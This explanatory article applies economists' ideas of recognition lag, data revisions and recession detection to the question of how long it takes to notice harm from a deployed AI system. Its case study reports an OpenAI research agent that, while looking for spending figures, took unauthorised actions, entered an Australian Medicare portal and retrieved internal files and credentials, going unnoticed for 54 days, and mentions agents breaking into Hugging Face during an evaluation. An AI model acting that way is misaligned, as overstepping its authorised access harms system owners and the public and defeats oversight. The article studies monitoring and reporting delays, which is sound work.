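# Recognition lag: how long it takes to notice that a deployed AI system is causing harm

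## What recognition lag is and which delays it consists of

Recognition lag is the time between when a harm starts and when someone able to act on it notices. The harm might come from an AI system such as a chatbot, a driverless car or a software agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own). If the system injures *h* people a day and *L* days pass before anyone able to intervene notices, it has injured *h* × *L* people before any response begins.

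A woman who sees that a chatbot has given her brother dangerous advice has recognised a harm, but the lag continues until the developer, a regulator or someone else who can change the chatbot learns of it. A company whose servers hold a record of the harm has not recognised it until an employee reads that record.

### The term in economics

Economists faced this problem first, in recessions. A government or central bank that wants to soften a downturn must first detect it, using statistics that arrive weeks or months late. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), Milton Friedman divided the lag in any such policy into three delays: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. He noted that the first delay could in principle be negative, if forecasters could see a downturn before it came. Given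 their record, he thought it better to rely on a prompt reading of current conditions, which makes the delay positive, and he did not expect it to be negligible. He proposed letting the budget respond automatically. When incomes fall, an income tax collects less money whether or not anybody has noticed a recession, so that part of policy has no recognition lag.

John Kareken and Robert Solow, in *Lags in Monetary Policy* (1963), separated an inside lag, which covers everything until the authorities act, from an outside lag, which runs from the action until the economy responds. Recognition lag is the first part of the inside lag. The rest, when officials know about the problem but are still deciding what to do, is usually called decision lag or action lag. The division is useful because a remedy for one lag may not shorten the others. Faster statistics help officials see a recession sooner,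 but they don't help a committee agree faster or shorten the year it takes to turn a loan into a factory.

The scheme needs two additions before it fits AI. A central bank can often respond to a recession without settling what caused it, but who has to act on an AI harm depends on what caused it. People also feel a recession while it is happening, whereas people harmed by an AI system may not know until someone tells them.

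### The chain of dates

For an AI system, seven dates divide the lag:

- $t_0$, onset: the harm, or the raised rate of harm, begins.
- $t_1$, first trace: some record somewhere registers the event, such as a server log, a hospital file or a saved conversation.
- $t_2$, report: the event enters a record that the monitor can see, the monitor being whoever has the job of watching for harm.
- $t_3$, detection: an alarm goes off, or a reviewer picks the event out.
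- $t_4$, attribution: someone establishes that the AI system caused the harm.
- $t_5$, decision: someone with authority settles what to do.
- $t_6$, notice: the people or organisations affected learn what happened.

The total is a sum of six intervals:

$$t_6 - t_0 = (t_1 - t_0) + (t_2 - t_1) + (t_3 - t_2) + (t_4 - t_3) + (t_5 - t_4) + (t_6 - t_5)$$

The first four terms make up the recognition lag of the monitor, who usually works for the developer. The last two would fall under decision and action in the economists' scheme. But the people affected can often protect themselves once they know, so they are also "someone able to act". Their recognition lag includes all six terms.

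Two of the standard names each cover more than one term. Reporting delay, the time from a harmful event to its first entry in a record that the monitor can see, is $t_2 - t_0$. Detection delay, the time from a change in the rate of harm to the alarm that signals it, is $t_3 - t_0$. Detection delay includes reporting delay, so adding the two counts the reporting delay twice.

Since the total lag is the sum of these intervals, a remedy that works on only one can save at most the length of that interval. Better monitoring software, for example, may help a company find harm sooner without shortening the time it then takes to notify people. The intervals are long for unrelated reasons. The first trace comes late where nobody keeps logs or where the harm leaves no record, as when a hiring model turns away good applicants who never learn why. Better record-keeping or deliberate measurement helps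 there. The report comes late when the wrong people hold the record or nobody reads it, and the remedy is a reporting channel or someone assigned to read the records. Detection often has to wait for more reports because a handful of cases looks like chance. Attribution takes investigation. The time to a decision depends on whether anyone settled in advance who has the authority to make it, and the time to notice depends on knowing whom to contact and being willing to do so before all the facts are in.

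Some of the seven dates can coincide. For example, when a son writes to a developer that its chatbot told his father to stop taking insulin, he submits a report and a claim about the cause in the same message.

Some harms occur all the time at a low rate, and for these the onset is a change in the rate. Suppose a chatbot's developer receives 40 complaints about dangerous medical advice in March and 60 in April. The developer first has to look at exposure, the amount of use over which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. If the number of conversations also grew by half, the rate has not changed, and an alarm set to go off at 50 complaints would have given a false alarm in April. The false alarm rate is how often an alarm goes off when nothing has changed. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate, but it also means a real change takes longer to detect.

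Late complaints make the counts for recent months too low. Suppose the developer has 35 complaints about May when the month ends, and knows from experience that about half of any month's complaints arrive later. A reasonable estimate for May is then 70. An estimate of the present or recent past that adjusts for data not yet received is called a nowcast. This nowcast does not account for complaints that nobody ever files. The reporting share is the fraction of harmful events that ever reach the monitor's record. If it drops, harm can grow while the complaint count stays the same.

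### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, publishes figures such as spending. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation. OpenAI had asked the model to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had difficulty finding the figures and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised, including retrieving internal files. The company's review found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

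This was an internal research agent acting on a live government system. The model was experimental, OpenAI did not intend to release it, and it lacked the full safeguards of the versions that customers use. The damage was modest as far as anyone has established, but the case is a good example because it is well documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws its timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released through parliament on 23 November. Those documents time some of the steps to the minute and the onset to within about an hour, which is possible for few AI harms.

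| Date in Australia | Event | Days since previous step | Days since access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | – | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has the incident on file | 54 | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team reads the email | 1 | 84 |
| 14 September | The team begins validation | 3 | 87 |
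| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 1 | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office knows | 4 | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister tells the public | 5 | 97 |

Other accounts give slightly different numbers because of the time difference between Australia and the United States. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days from then to the email of 10 September. But the agent got in at around four or five in the morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, which was late morning on 18 June in San Francisco. The email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September in Australia, when it was still 9 September in California. The 84-day count therefore starts on an American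 date and ends on an Australian one, and the interval is 83 days on either calendar alone. The 54 days to discovery are the same on both calendars (18 June to 11 August in the United States, 19 June to 12 August in Australia), as are the 97 days to the announcement, which Albanese made in New York on 23 September local time.

The 54 days are the largest item, and hardly any of them went on waiting for a trace. OpenAI's own records of the run held the evidence from the start, and nobody had looked. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) ties the discovery to a different event. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the company then began to go back over earlier training and evaluation activity to see whom else its models had affected. That review covered billions of runs. Had the July incident not happened,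 the June one might well have stayed unread for longer. (Strictly, 54 days is a ceiling. The tabled documents place the internal note "by" 12 August, and OpenAI's public statement speaks only of mid-August.)

By early October OpenAI was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day to have its models go through about 50 petabytes of records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), and it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), Ax Sharma, head of research at the firm Manifold Security, says that companies running their own agents should assume they cannot see such behaviour either, unless they monitor the agents' actions in real time. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and blocked live internet access in the affected research environments. Like Friedman's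 automatic budget, the block takes effect without anyone having to notice a problem first.

Attribution, decision and notice together took the next 29 days. Attribution can't have taken much of that time, since the runs were OpenAI's own. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and that it had learned it should inform people even with partial information. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) treats the delay as evidence of a gap in regulation, because companies now decide for themselves what to report and when. A legal deadline that runs from discovery could have shortened these 29 days, though not the 54 days before them.

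Two more weeks went by inside the Australian government. OpenAI had emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened the email at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September, 35 and a half hours after it arrived. Validation began on the Monday and ended on the Tuesday, when the agency confirmed that the vulnerability existed and, as Coker reports, the matter went to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of it nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its message, but Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September, according to Guardian reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny.

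This case departed from the chain's usual order. The email named an OpenAI model as the cause, so the agency had an attribution before it had established that anything had happened. It still had to do some checking, since an address open to the public will also receive mistaken claims.

A figure for recognition lag means little unless we know whose lag it is. In this case, the lag was 54 days for OpenAI. For Services Australia it was 84 days if reading the email counts as recognition, or 88 if confirmation does. It was 92 days for the Prime Minister's office and 97 for the public.

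Adding up the delays also shows where time could have been saved. Services Australia would have saved at most a day and a half by watching its inbox around the clock. An email from OpenAI on the day of discovery would have saved up to 29 days, and having someone read the agent's records in June would have saved up to 54. These are upper limits because shortening one interval could have lengthened another. For example, the agency might have taken longer to validate an earlier, less detailed notice from OpenAI.

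Kwon also agreed, at the same hearing, that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. With only its own monitoring, the agency might still be unaware of the breach, and the lag would not yet have ended. This makes it hard to say how long recognition usually takes. Lag can be measured only after someone has recognised the harm, so an average over documented cases leaves out harms that are still unrecognised, some of which may be very old.

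The account of the incident also changed after it became public. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. In a statement from the end of that month, which Gibson reproduces, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The reported number of Australian government websites involved rose too. On 24 September Albanese named one and said that investigators were looking for others. Four days later OpenAI described four in a statement, and by the hearing of 6 October it had confirmed at least five.

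Economists call a data series as it stood on a given past date a vintage, and the difference between an earlier and a later published value for the same period a revision. The count of websites was one in the first September vintage, four in a second September vintage and five in the October vintage, so it was revised by three and then by one. A revision is news if nobody could have predicted it from the first figure, and noise if it corrects a measurement error in that figure. The official who opened OpenAI's email on 11 September had to judge its urgency from the first vintage alone, which did not include the credentials.

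## How economic statistics are revised and what the revisions do to decisions

Like the official who opened OpenAI's email, central bankers have to judge from the first published figures, and they do so every month. But economists have saved earlier versions of the main US statistics going back to 1965, which lets them and anyone else check how wrong the first figures tend to be and whether a careful reader could have corrected them at the time.

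### Why the first figure changes

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics documents every step of how it estimates payroll employment, and Decker (2026) describes those steps in *Measuring Payroll Employment*. Each month the Bureau surveys more than 600,000 workplaces, which hold about a quarter of the country's payroll jobs. It calculates how fast employment grew at the workplaces that answered both this month and last month, then applies that growth rate to last month's total.

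Some employers answer late, so the Bureau publishes a first estimate and revises it in each of the next two months as more answers arrive. It also recalculates its seasonal factors every month. Shops hire in December and let people go in January, and the Bureau removes this usual pattern to show the underlying change. Each new month of data changes the estimate of what is usual, so an earlier figure can change even if no employer has changed an answer. Decker finds that new seasonal factors accounted for about two thirds of the monthly revisions between 2021 and 2024 but less than a tenth in 2025, when most of the rest came from changes in the survey data, such as late answers.

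The survey also misses new businesses, which can't enter the sample until at least a year after they hire their first employee. And a business that has closed is hard to tell from one that hasn't replied. The Bureau fills part of this gap with a statistical model of business openings and closures. In the year to March 2025, the model accounted for more than 70% of the private-sector job growth in the monthly releases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions*, the model generally makes first estimates more accurate. But it can make them less accurate when the economy is changing quickly, which is when people most need the figures.

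Since each month's total builds on the last, errors accumulate. Once a year, in a revision called the benchmark, the Bureau replaces its March estimate with a count taken mostly from unemployment insurance tax records, which nearly all employers file. It then spreads the correction back over the previous eleven months in a straight line. This makes the level more accurate but gives almost no information about when the error arose. If the survey overstated hiring only in the autumn, the revised series will show a weaker summer too, and no later revision will correct that.

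GDP estimates draw on many more sources and are revised for longer. *News or Noise?* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) describes the schedule for gross national product (GNP), the main measure of output in the United States before GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis published the first detailed estimate about 15 days after the quarter ended. By then it had only two of the three months of data for most of investment, government spending and trade, so it had to project the third. It published new estimates after 45 and 75 days, revised the previous three years every July, and made a benchmark revision roughly every five years using economic censuses.

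Benchmarks can also introduce new definitions and methods, such as counting business software as investment. Croushore and Stark (2002), in *Is Macroeconomic Research Robust to Alternative Data Sets?*, call these changes structural revisions and distinguish them from information-based revisions, which the agency makes when it has learned more about the same quantity. The two are hard to separate in practice because they often arrive in the same release.

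### How to read a table of vintages

Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, set out to record what data an economist could have looked up on any given date. The work took them eight years, even though in principle it only meant typing old figures into spreadsheets. One reason was that old publications often didn't say when a revision had come out. The data set has one vintage per quarter, starting in November 1965, and each vintage contains only what was available on the 15th of its month.

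The extract below is from the table of US real output in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis* (Croushore, 2008). The figures are in billions of constant dollars.

| Quarter measured | Nov 1965 vintage | Feb 1966 vintage | May 1966 vintage | Feb 2008 vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 Q2 | 309.0 | 309.0 | 309.0 | 1,568.7 |
| 1947 Q3 | 309.6 | 309.6 | 309.6 | 1,568.0 |
| 1965 Q3 | 609.1 | 613.0 | 613.0 | 3,214.1 |
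| 1965 Q4 | – | 621.7 | 624.4 | 3,291.8 |
| 1966 Q1 | – | – | 633.8 | 3,372.3 |

Each column holds everything a reader could see on one date. Each row shows the successive estimates for one quarter, and the last number in each column is a first release. The huge jump in the 2008 column mostly reflects a change in the year whose prices the agency uses, so growth rates are easier to compare than levels. Output grew by 1.4% in the last quarter of 1965 according to the February 1966 vintage, 1.9% according to the May vintage, and 2.4% according to the 2008 vintage. Both levels used to calculate growth have to come from the same column. Comparing February's 621.7 with November's 609.1 would give 2.1%, a growth rate that appears in no vintage. Revisions can also change the sign of growth, as in the third quarter of 1947, when output rose slightly according to the 1960s vintages but fell slightly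 according to the 2008 one.

Croushore also follows the growth of US consumer spending in the second quarter of 1973 through 138 vintages. The government first announced 0.8%, then revised it to 0.4% a month later, 0.6% a year later, and 0.2% in January 1976. The figure first turned negative in July 1976, three years after the initial release. It reached −1.3% in 1982 and then climbed back to −0.2% by December 2003. Someone asking in 1974 whether households had cut their spending in that quarter would have got the wrong answer by today's figures, however carefully they read the statistics.

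Upward and downward revisions to different quarters do not reliably cancel out, so even averages over several years can change. Consumer spending grew by 2.1% a year from 1990 to 1994 in the August 1999 vintage of the data, and by 2.6% a year in the August 2007 vintage. Revisions to components can be much larger than revisions to totals. Croushore and Stark (2001) report that business investment grew by 5.7% a year over roughly the same period in the 1995 vintage, but by 2.7% in the 1999 vintage. The difference arose largely because the government had changed how it weighted goods whose relative prices shift, especially computers.

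The main use of such a data set is the real-time test, which runs a method using only the vintages available at each past date. Methods that look good on revised data often fail this test. *Real-Time Historical Dataset Enhances Accuracy of Economic Analyses* (Fernandez, Koenig and Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, 2012) gives the example of the British pound, whose exchange rate is predictable over short horizons with revised data but not with the data traders had at the time.

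### News and noise

Whether a reader should adjust a first estimate before it is revised depends on the kind of error it contains. If $x$ is the first estimate and $y$ is the final one, which we treat as the truth, then the revision is $r = y - x$. Mankiw and Shapiro compare two extreme cases.

In the noise case, the agency publishes a raw measurement, $x = y + u$, where the error $u$ has nothing to do with the true value. In the news case, the agency publishes the best forecast it can make from what it has, so $y = x + e$, where $e$ is unrelated to $x$ or to anything else known at the time. A regression separates them:

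$$r = \alpha + \beta x + \varepsilon$$

Under news, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero. Under noise, an unusually high first figure is probably high partly by mistake, so it tends to come down. The slope is then negative:

$$\beta = -\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_y^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the true values and $\sigma_u^2$ the variance of the error.

For example, suppose true growth is 1% or 3% with equal probability, and the survey reading is one percentage point too high or too low, also with equal probability. That gives four equally likely cases. The agency can publish either the reading itself or the average true growth across the cases that share that reading.

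| True growth | Survey reading | Revision to the reading | Best estimate | Revision to the best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

If the agency publishes the raw reading, a first figure of 0 is always revised up and a first figure of 4 is always revised down. The regression slope is −0.5, as the formula predicts when both variances equal one. A reader who knows this can improve on the published number by moving it halfway towards the long-run average of 2. If the agency publishes the best estimate instead, the slope is zero and the reader cannot improve on it. Half of the first figures are still wrong by a full point, so news revisions can be as large as any other kind even though they are impossible to predict.

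The example also illustrates a second test. The raw readings vary more than the truth (a variance of 2 against 1), while the best estimates vary less (0.5) because a good forecast excludes unpredictable variation. Later vintages should therefore vary more than earlier ones if revisions are news, and less if they are noise.

Mankiw and Shapiro ran these tests on US output growth for 1976 to 1982. The standard deviation of real growth rose from 3.8 percentage points in the earliest estimate to 4.6 in the final one, as expected if revisions reflect new information. When they regressed the total revision on the 15-day estimate, the slope was −0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Interest rates and stock prices didn't predict the revisions either. The one exception was the small revision between the 45-day and 75-day estimates, which tended to be upward. They had only 28 quarters of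 data and admitted that they could have missed a weak pattern.

Those unpredictable revisions were large. The standard deviation of the change from the 15-day estimate to the final one was 2.2 percentage points at an annual rate. When the first figure showed no growth, the final figure had an 18% chance of exceeding 2%. *The Nature of GNP Revisions*, a Cleveland Fed working paper, puts the average size of the same revision at 1.6 percentage points for 1974 to 1984, when growth averaged only 2.9%.

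Early figures for the money supply, by contrast, behaved as noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that the difference comes from how the two agencies worked. Staff at the Bureau of Economic Analysis met before release to adjust the output figures using their judgement. The Federal Reserve may have been reluctant to use discretion in its money supply figures because it also tried to control the money supply. Croushore gives an example of how a statistical agency can adjust a figure. The agency's sample points to growth of 1.2%, employment and productivity together suggest 2.5%, and income data suggest 0.8%. If past experience supports equal weights, the agency publishes the average, 1.5%.

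Later tests gave more mixed results. In their 2002 paper, Croushore and Stark looked at seven US series from 1965 to 1995. First-year revisions behaved like news in all seven, but later revisions did so only for output in current prices. For consumer spending, the revision between the first and third years had a correlation of −0.44 with the first release, a clear sign of noise. Fernandez and colleagues found predictable revisions in at least one series in 16 of 26 OECD countries. Nearly all of these revisions were upward, so statistical agencies' first estimates of growth and prices seem to be too low.

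A pattern in revisions that is clear in hindsight may not have been visible at the time, or may come from a new definition that nobody could have foreseen. Croushore lists only four studies that had explicitly forecast revisions in real time, one of them for GDP in Japan and the United Kingdom. When a pattern is real, the statistical agency can remove it. After researchers found that revisions to industrial production were predictable, the Federal Reserve changed how it compiled the data, and the revisions were no longer predictable.

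### Interest rates set from first estimates

In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula for the federal funds rate, the overnight interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers:

$$i = 2 + \pi + 0.5(\pi - 2) + 0.5g$$

Here $\pi$ is inflation and $g$ is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. Suppose inflation is 4% and the latest figures put output 4% below its sustainable level. The rule gives an interest rate of 2 + 4 + 1 − 2 = 5%. If revised figures later show that there was no gap, the correct rate was 7%, and the central bank set its rate two points too low despite following the rule exactly.

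Orphanides (1998) applied the interest-rate rule to the data that officials had at the time. The recommended rates differed considerably from those based on revised data, and they were still changing substantially a year after the quarter in question. The revisions made within a year had a larger standard deviation than the quarterly changes in the actual federal funds rate. A central bank following the rule could therefore have had to move its rate more to correct last year's setting than to respond to any new event.

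*Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (Orphanides, 2001), the published version of the 1998 paper, adds that historians who use revised data to estimate how the Federal Reserve behaved will describe it wrongly, because they credit officials with knowledge they didn't have. For 1987 to 1992, the 1998 paper found that a simple rule using the Federal Reserve staff's own forecasts fitted policy better than Taylor's version, though the revised data largely hid this.

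Most of the trouble with output gaps, however, comes from estimating how much an economy can sustainably produce, not from revised data. Nobody can observe that level, so economists estimate it as a trend through past output. Decisions depend on the latest point in the trend, which has data on only one side, while earlier points have data on both. Suppose output runs 100, 104, 108, 112, 114, 116, 118, 120, with growth falling permanently from four units a year to two after the fourth year. An analyst in the sixth year sees 116, continues the old trend to 120, and reports a gap of about −3%. Two more years of data make it clear that the trend itself had bent and the gap was zero, even though none of the earlier figures were revised.

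Orphanides and Simon van Norden measured the size of this problem for the United States in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2002). They estimated each past gap from the data available at the time, then from final data cut off at the same date, and then from the full final series. The first two estimates differ because of revised data, and the last two because of later observations. The total revisions were about as large as the gaps themselves. Data revisions mattered, but most of the error came from the lack of later observations, known as the end-of-sample problem, and would have remained even if the first figures had been perfect. A later paper by the same pair, cited in Croushore's *Forecasting with Real-Time Data Vintages* (2010), found that real-time gaps are too uncertain to forecast inflation reliably. Fernandez and colleagues found much the same for the G7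 countries.

Orphanides thinks this helps to explain the high inflation of the 1970s. Productivity growth slowed around the start of the decade, but official estimates of what the economy could produce took years to reflect it. Like the analyst in the sixth year, officials saw slack that wasn't there. In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, Orphanides (2002) calculated the rates that Taylor's rule would have given using the data published at the time, and they were not very different from the rates the Federal Reserve set. On this account, a policy that economists now regard as sensible produced the inflation because it relied on a bad estimate.

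Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler had given a different explanation in *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability* (2000). Using revised data, they estimated that before 1979 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by less than the rise in expected inflation, so borrowing became cheaper in real terms when it should have become more expensive. When Orphanides repeated the analysis in 2004 with staff forecasts from the time, he found that policy responded strongly to expected inflation both before and after 1979. The difference was that it responded more strongly to the output gap before 1979.

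A central bank should respond more firmly to inflation if Clarida, Galí and Gertler are right, and put less weight on the gap if Orphanides is. His calculation shows that mistaken estimates of the gap were enough to produce roughly the interest rates of the 1970s, but not that they were the reason for those rates. Officials could have set the same low rates under political pressure, or because they doubted that interest rates would do much about inflation. To decide between these explanations, we would have to know how far the committee relied on the official gap estimates, and we can't learn that from interest rate data alone.

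### The payroll benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025), published on 9 September 2025, estimated that the United States had 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than previously reported, a revision of 0.6% of employment. The final revision, published on 11 February 2026 in the Bureau's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026), was 862,000, or 0.5%, which was 49,000 smaller than the preliminary estimate. Revisions averaged 0.2% over the previous ten years, although the revision for March 2024 was also large, at 598,000 according to the Bureau.

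An error of half a percent is harmless for someone who wants to know how many jobs there are, but most readers of the monthly release want to know how fast employment is growing. Spread over twelve months, 862,000 jobs come to about 72,000 a month, a sizeable part of the growth a typical monthly report shows. The error began to build in April 2024, just after the previous benchmark date. The Bureau published its first estimate of the error 17 months later, and the correction entered the official series after 22 months, though analysts can usually make a rough estimate some months early from the quarterly tax-record counts.

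The Bureau's preliminary research found two likely causes. Employers reported fewer workers in their tax records than in the survey, and employers that did not answer the survey reported less employment in their tax records than those that did. Decker calculated that the model of business openings and closures, which people often blame, accounted for only about 14% of the 2025 revision to private payrolls.

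Decker also shows that someone who watches only the Bureau's published collection rate can miss a fall in survey response. The collection rate is the share of active participants who send in their answers, and at the third estimate it has stayed fairly stable. Employers who refuse to take part, or who have been silent for several months, don't count as active. The response rate, which includes them, has fallen markedly.

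The monthly revisions have also grown. From the first to the third estimate, they averaged 0.028% of private employment in 2015–2019 and 0.065% in 2020–2025. In 2025 the average was 0.059%, or about 80,000 jobs. Recent revisions have been mostly downward, but such runs have not lasted, and there was no clear direction between 2015 and 2019, so the recent pattern may not justify marking down each new figure in advance.

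The following year's benchmark revision looks much smaller. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) gives a preliminary estimate of −79,000, or 0.1%, for March 2026, with the final figure due in February 2027. The total is small because larger errors in individual industries offset each other. The survey seems to have overstated retail employment by about 155,000 and understated transport and warehousing employment by about 135,000. A reader interested in either of those industries would have been misled, even though the national figure was nearly right.

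### Which first releases are usable

Series that are never revised are simpler to use, but they aren't necessarily better. Exchange rates and security prices are generally not revised, as *How Do Data Revisions Affect the Evaluation and Conduct of Monetary Policy?* (2004) points out, because a price on a given day is a matter of record. Other series may go unrevised because there is nothing better to check them against. Decker notes that the US unemployment rate has no benchmark at all, and he doesn't count its stability in its favour. Croushore considers the US consumer price index inferior to a rival index that is revised, since the revisions bring in better methods and newer weights.

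If a series is revised, the usual revision has to be small compared with the movement that would call for action. The payroll survey meets this condition for the level of employment, but often not for growth in a single month. Users can partly compensate by waiting until several months show movement in the same direction, which lengthens the detection delay.

It also helps if the first figure is already the best available forecast, since the user can then take it as it stands. If the figure is noisy but the size of the noise is known and stable, the user can shrink the figure towards its average, as in the example above. Both cases are easier to handle than a bias that comes and goes.

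The average size of revisions in ordinary years can be a poor guide to how reliable early figures are when the economy changes direction. Croushore cites evidence that early GDP figures mislead at turning points and that revisions to industrial production become more erratic in recessions, which makes recessions harder to recognise. Any figure that depends on a trend has the same weakness, because the latest data can't yet show whether the trend has changed.

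Finally, somebody has to be able to check the early figures against an independent and fairly complete count that arrives soon enough to be useful, as the payroll tax records do within about two quarters. In February 2026 the payroll figures incorporated a near-complete count up to March 2025, while the monthly retail sales figures that feed into GDP incorporated annual data only up to 2022. The producer also has to keep the earlier figures. If each new figure overwrites the last, as can easily happen with a public count of AI incidents, users can't work out how large the revisions have been or whether they were predictable.

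## How recessions are recognised while the data are still changing

Anyone judging whether a recession has begun has to work from first figures like these. In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, makes the final decision. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee looks for a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It names the month when activity peaked and, later, the month when it reached its low point, or trough.

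### How long the official dates take

NBER created the committee in 1978. The table gives the committee's announcement dates, from NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements*, and the number of months between each turning point and its announcement.

| Peak | Announced | Months later | Trough | Announced | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 3 June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | 8 July 1981 | 12 |
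| July 1981 | 6 January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | 8 July 1983 | 8 |
| July 1990 | 25 April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | 22 December 1992 | 21 |
| March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 17 July 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 |
| February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 15 |

The committee took 7.3 months on average to announce a peak and 15.2 months to announce a trough. The recessions that began in 1990 and 2020 were over before it announced that they had started. It announced the end of another recession in July 1981, the same month that the economy peaked before the next one.

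The committee is deliberately slow because its dates become the historical record, and it would rather publish a date late than have to change it. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* explains that the committee waits until it has enough data to avoid major revisions. It also waits until activity has fallen so far that an immediate recovery would count as a new expansion rather than a continuation of the old one. The committee has not changed a date since 1978.

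A quicker and more mechanical rule would have given changing results for the 2001 recession as the data were revised. Newspapers often define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. In January 2002 the GDP figures showed no clear recession. By the end of that year, revised figures showed GDP falling in three successive quarters of 2001. Later revisions removed that pattern, and on current figures GDP did not fall for two quarters running. In 2008 the two-quarter rule would have been late. When the committee announced the December 2007 peak, official estimates still put GDP in each of the next two quarters above its level at the end of 2007. Under that rule, the committee would have had to wait another year and a half for the crucial revision, according to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center. It could act sooner because it relies mainly on monthly series, especially employment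 and personal income.

### The Sahm rule

A central bank can't wait a year, so economists have looked for faster rules. The best known comes from the economist Claudia Sahm, who proposed it in 2019. It uses only the unemployment rate $u$:

$$\bar u_t = \frac{u_t + u_{t-1} + u_{t-2}}{3}, \qquad S_t = \bar u_t - \min(\bar u_{t-1}, \ldots, \bar u_{t-12})$$

The Sahm rule averages the unemployment rate over the latest three months, then subtracts the lowest such average from the previous twelve months. It signals a recession when the difference, $S_t$, reaches 0.5 percentage points.

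Suppose unemployment has been 4.0% for more than a year and then starts to rise.

| Month | Unemployment rate (%) | Three-month average (%) | Sahm indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| April | 4.1 | 4.03 | 0.03 |
| May | 4.3 | 4.13 | 0.13 |
| June | 4.5 | 4.30 | 0.30 |
| July | 4.7 | 4.50 | 0.50 |

The rule signals a recession with the July figure, which comes out in early August. The rate was already half a point above its low by June, so averaging delayed the signal by a month. But averaging also reduces the effect of a single outlier. One reading of 4.5% among readings of 4.0% would have raised the indicator by only 0.17 points.

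In *Has the Recession Started?*, Michaillat and Saez (2024) tested the rule on the nine US recessions between 1960 and 2022. It detected all nine without a false alarm, on average 2.1 months after the official start. Someone using the rule in real time would have detected them roughly three to seven weeks later than that, because each month's figures come out early in the next month, and because Michaillat and Saez dated some signals to the month before the indicator crossed the threshold.

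The rule's clean record also partly reflects the choice of threshold, since 0.5 is the lowest value that gives no false alarms over those same years. The indicator touched 0.5 in June 2003, when there was no recession, so a slightly lower threshold would have given a false alarm. Outside that sample, the rule fails on US data from before 1960, and *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) finds that it performs poorly in Japan with the same threshold.

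The Sahm rule gave a false alarm in the United States in 2024. The indicator reached 0.53 in July, calculated from unemployment rates rounded to one decimal place. Using unrounded rates, Michaillat and Saez got 0.49, just below the 0.5 threshold. Rounding can change each three-month average by up to 0.05, and so the difference between two averages by up to 0.1. A month later, the unrounded indicator also crossed the threshold, at 0.54. Michaillat and Saez had also built the Michez rule, which adds job vacancies and signals a recession only when unemployment has risen and vacancies have fallen. Using this rule, they estimated a 48% chance of a recession in August 2024 and thought one might have started as early as March.

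No recession followed. Two years later the NBER still listed February 2020 as the latest peak, and it has never taken more than 12 months to announce a peak. The *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* on FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data website, uses the figures available in each month. It had fallen to 0.10 by May 2026.

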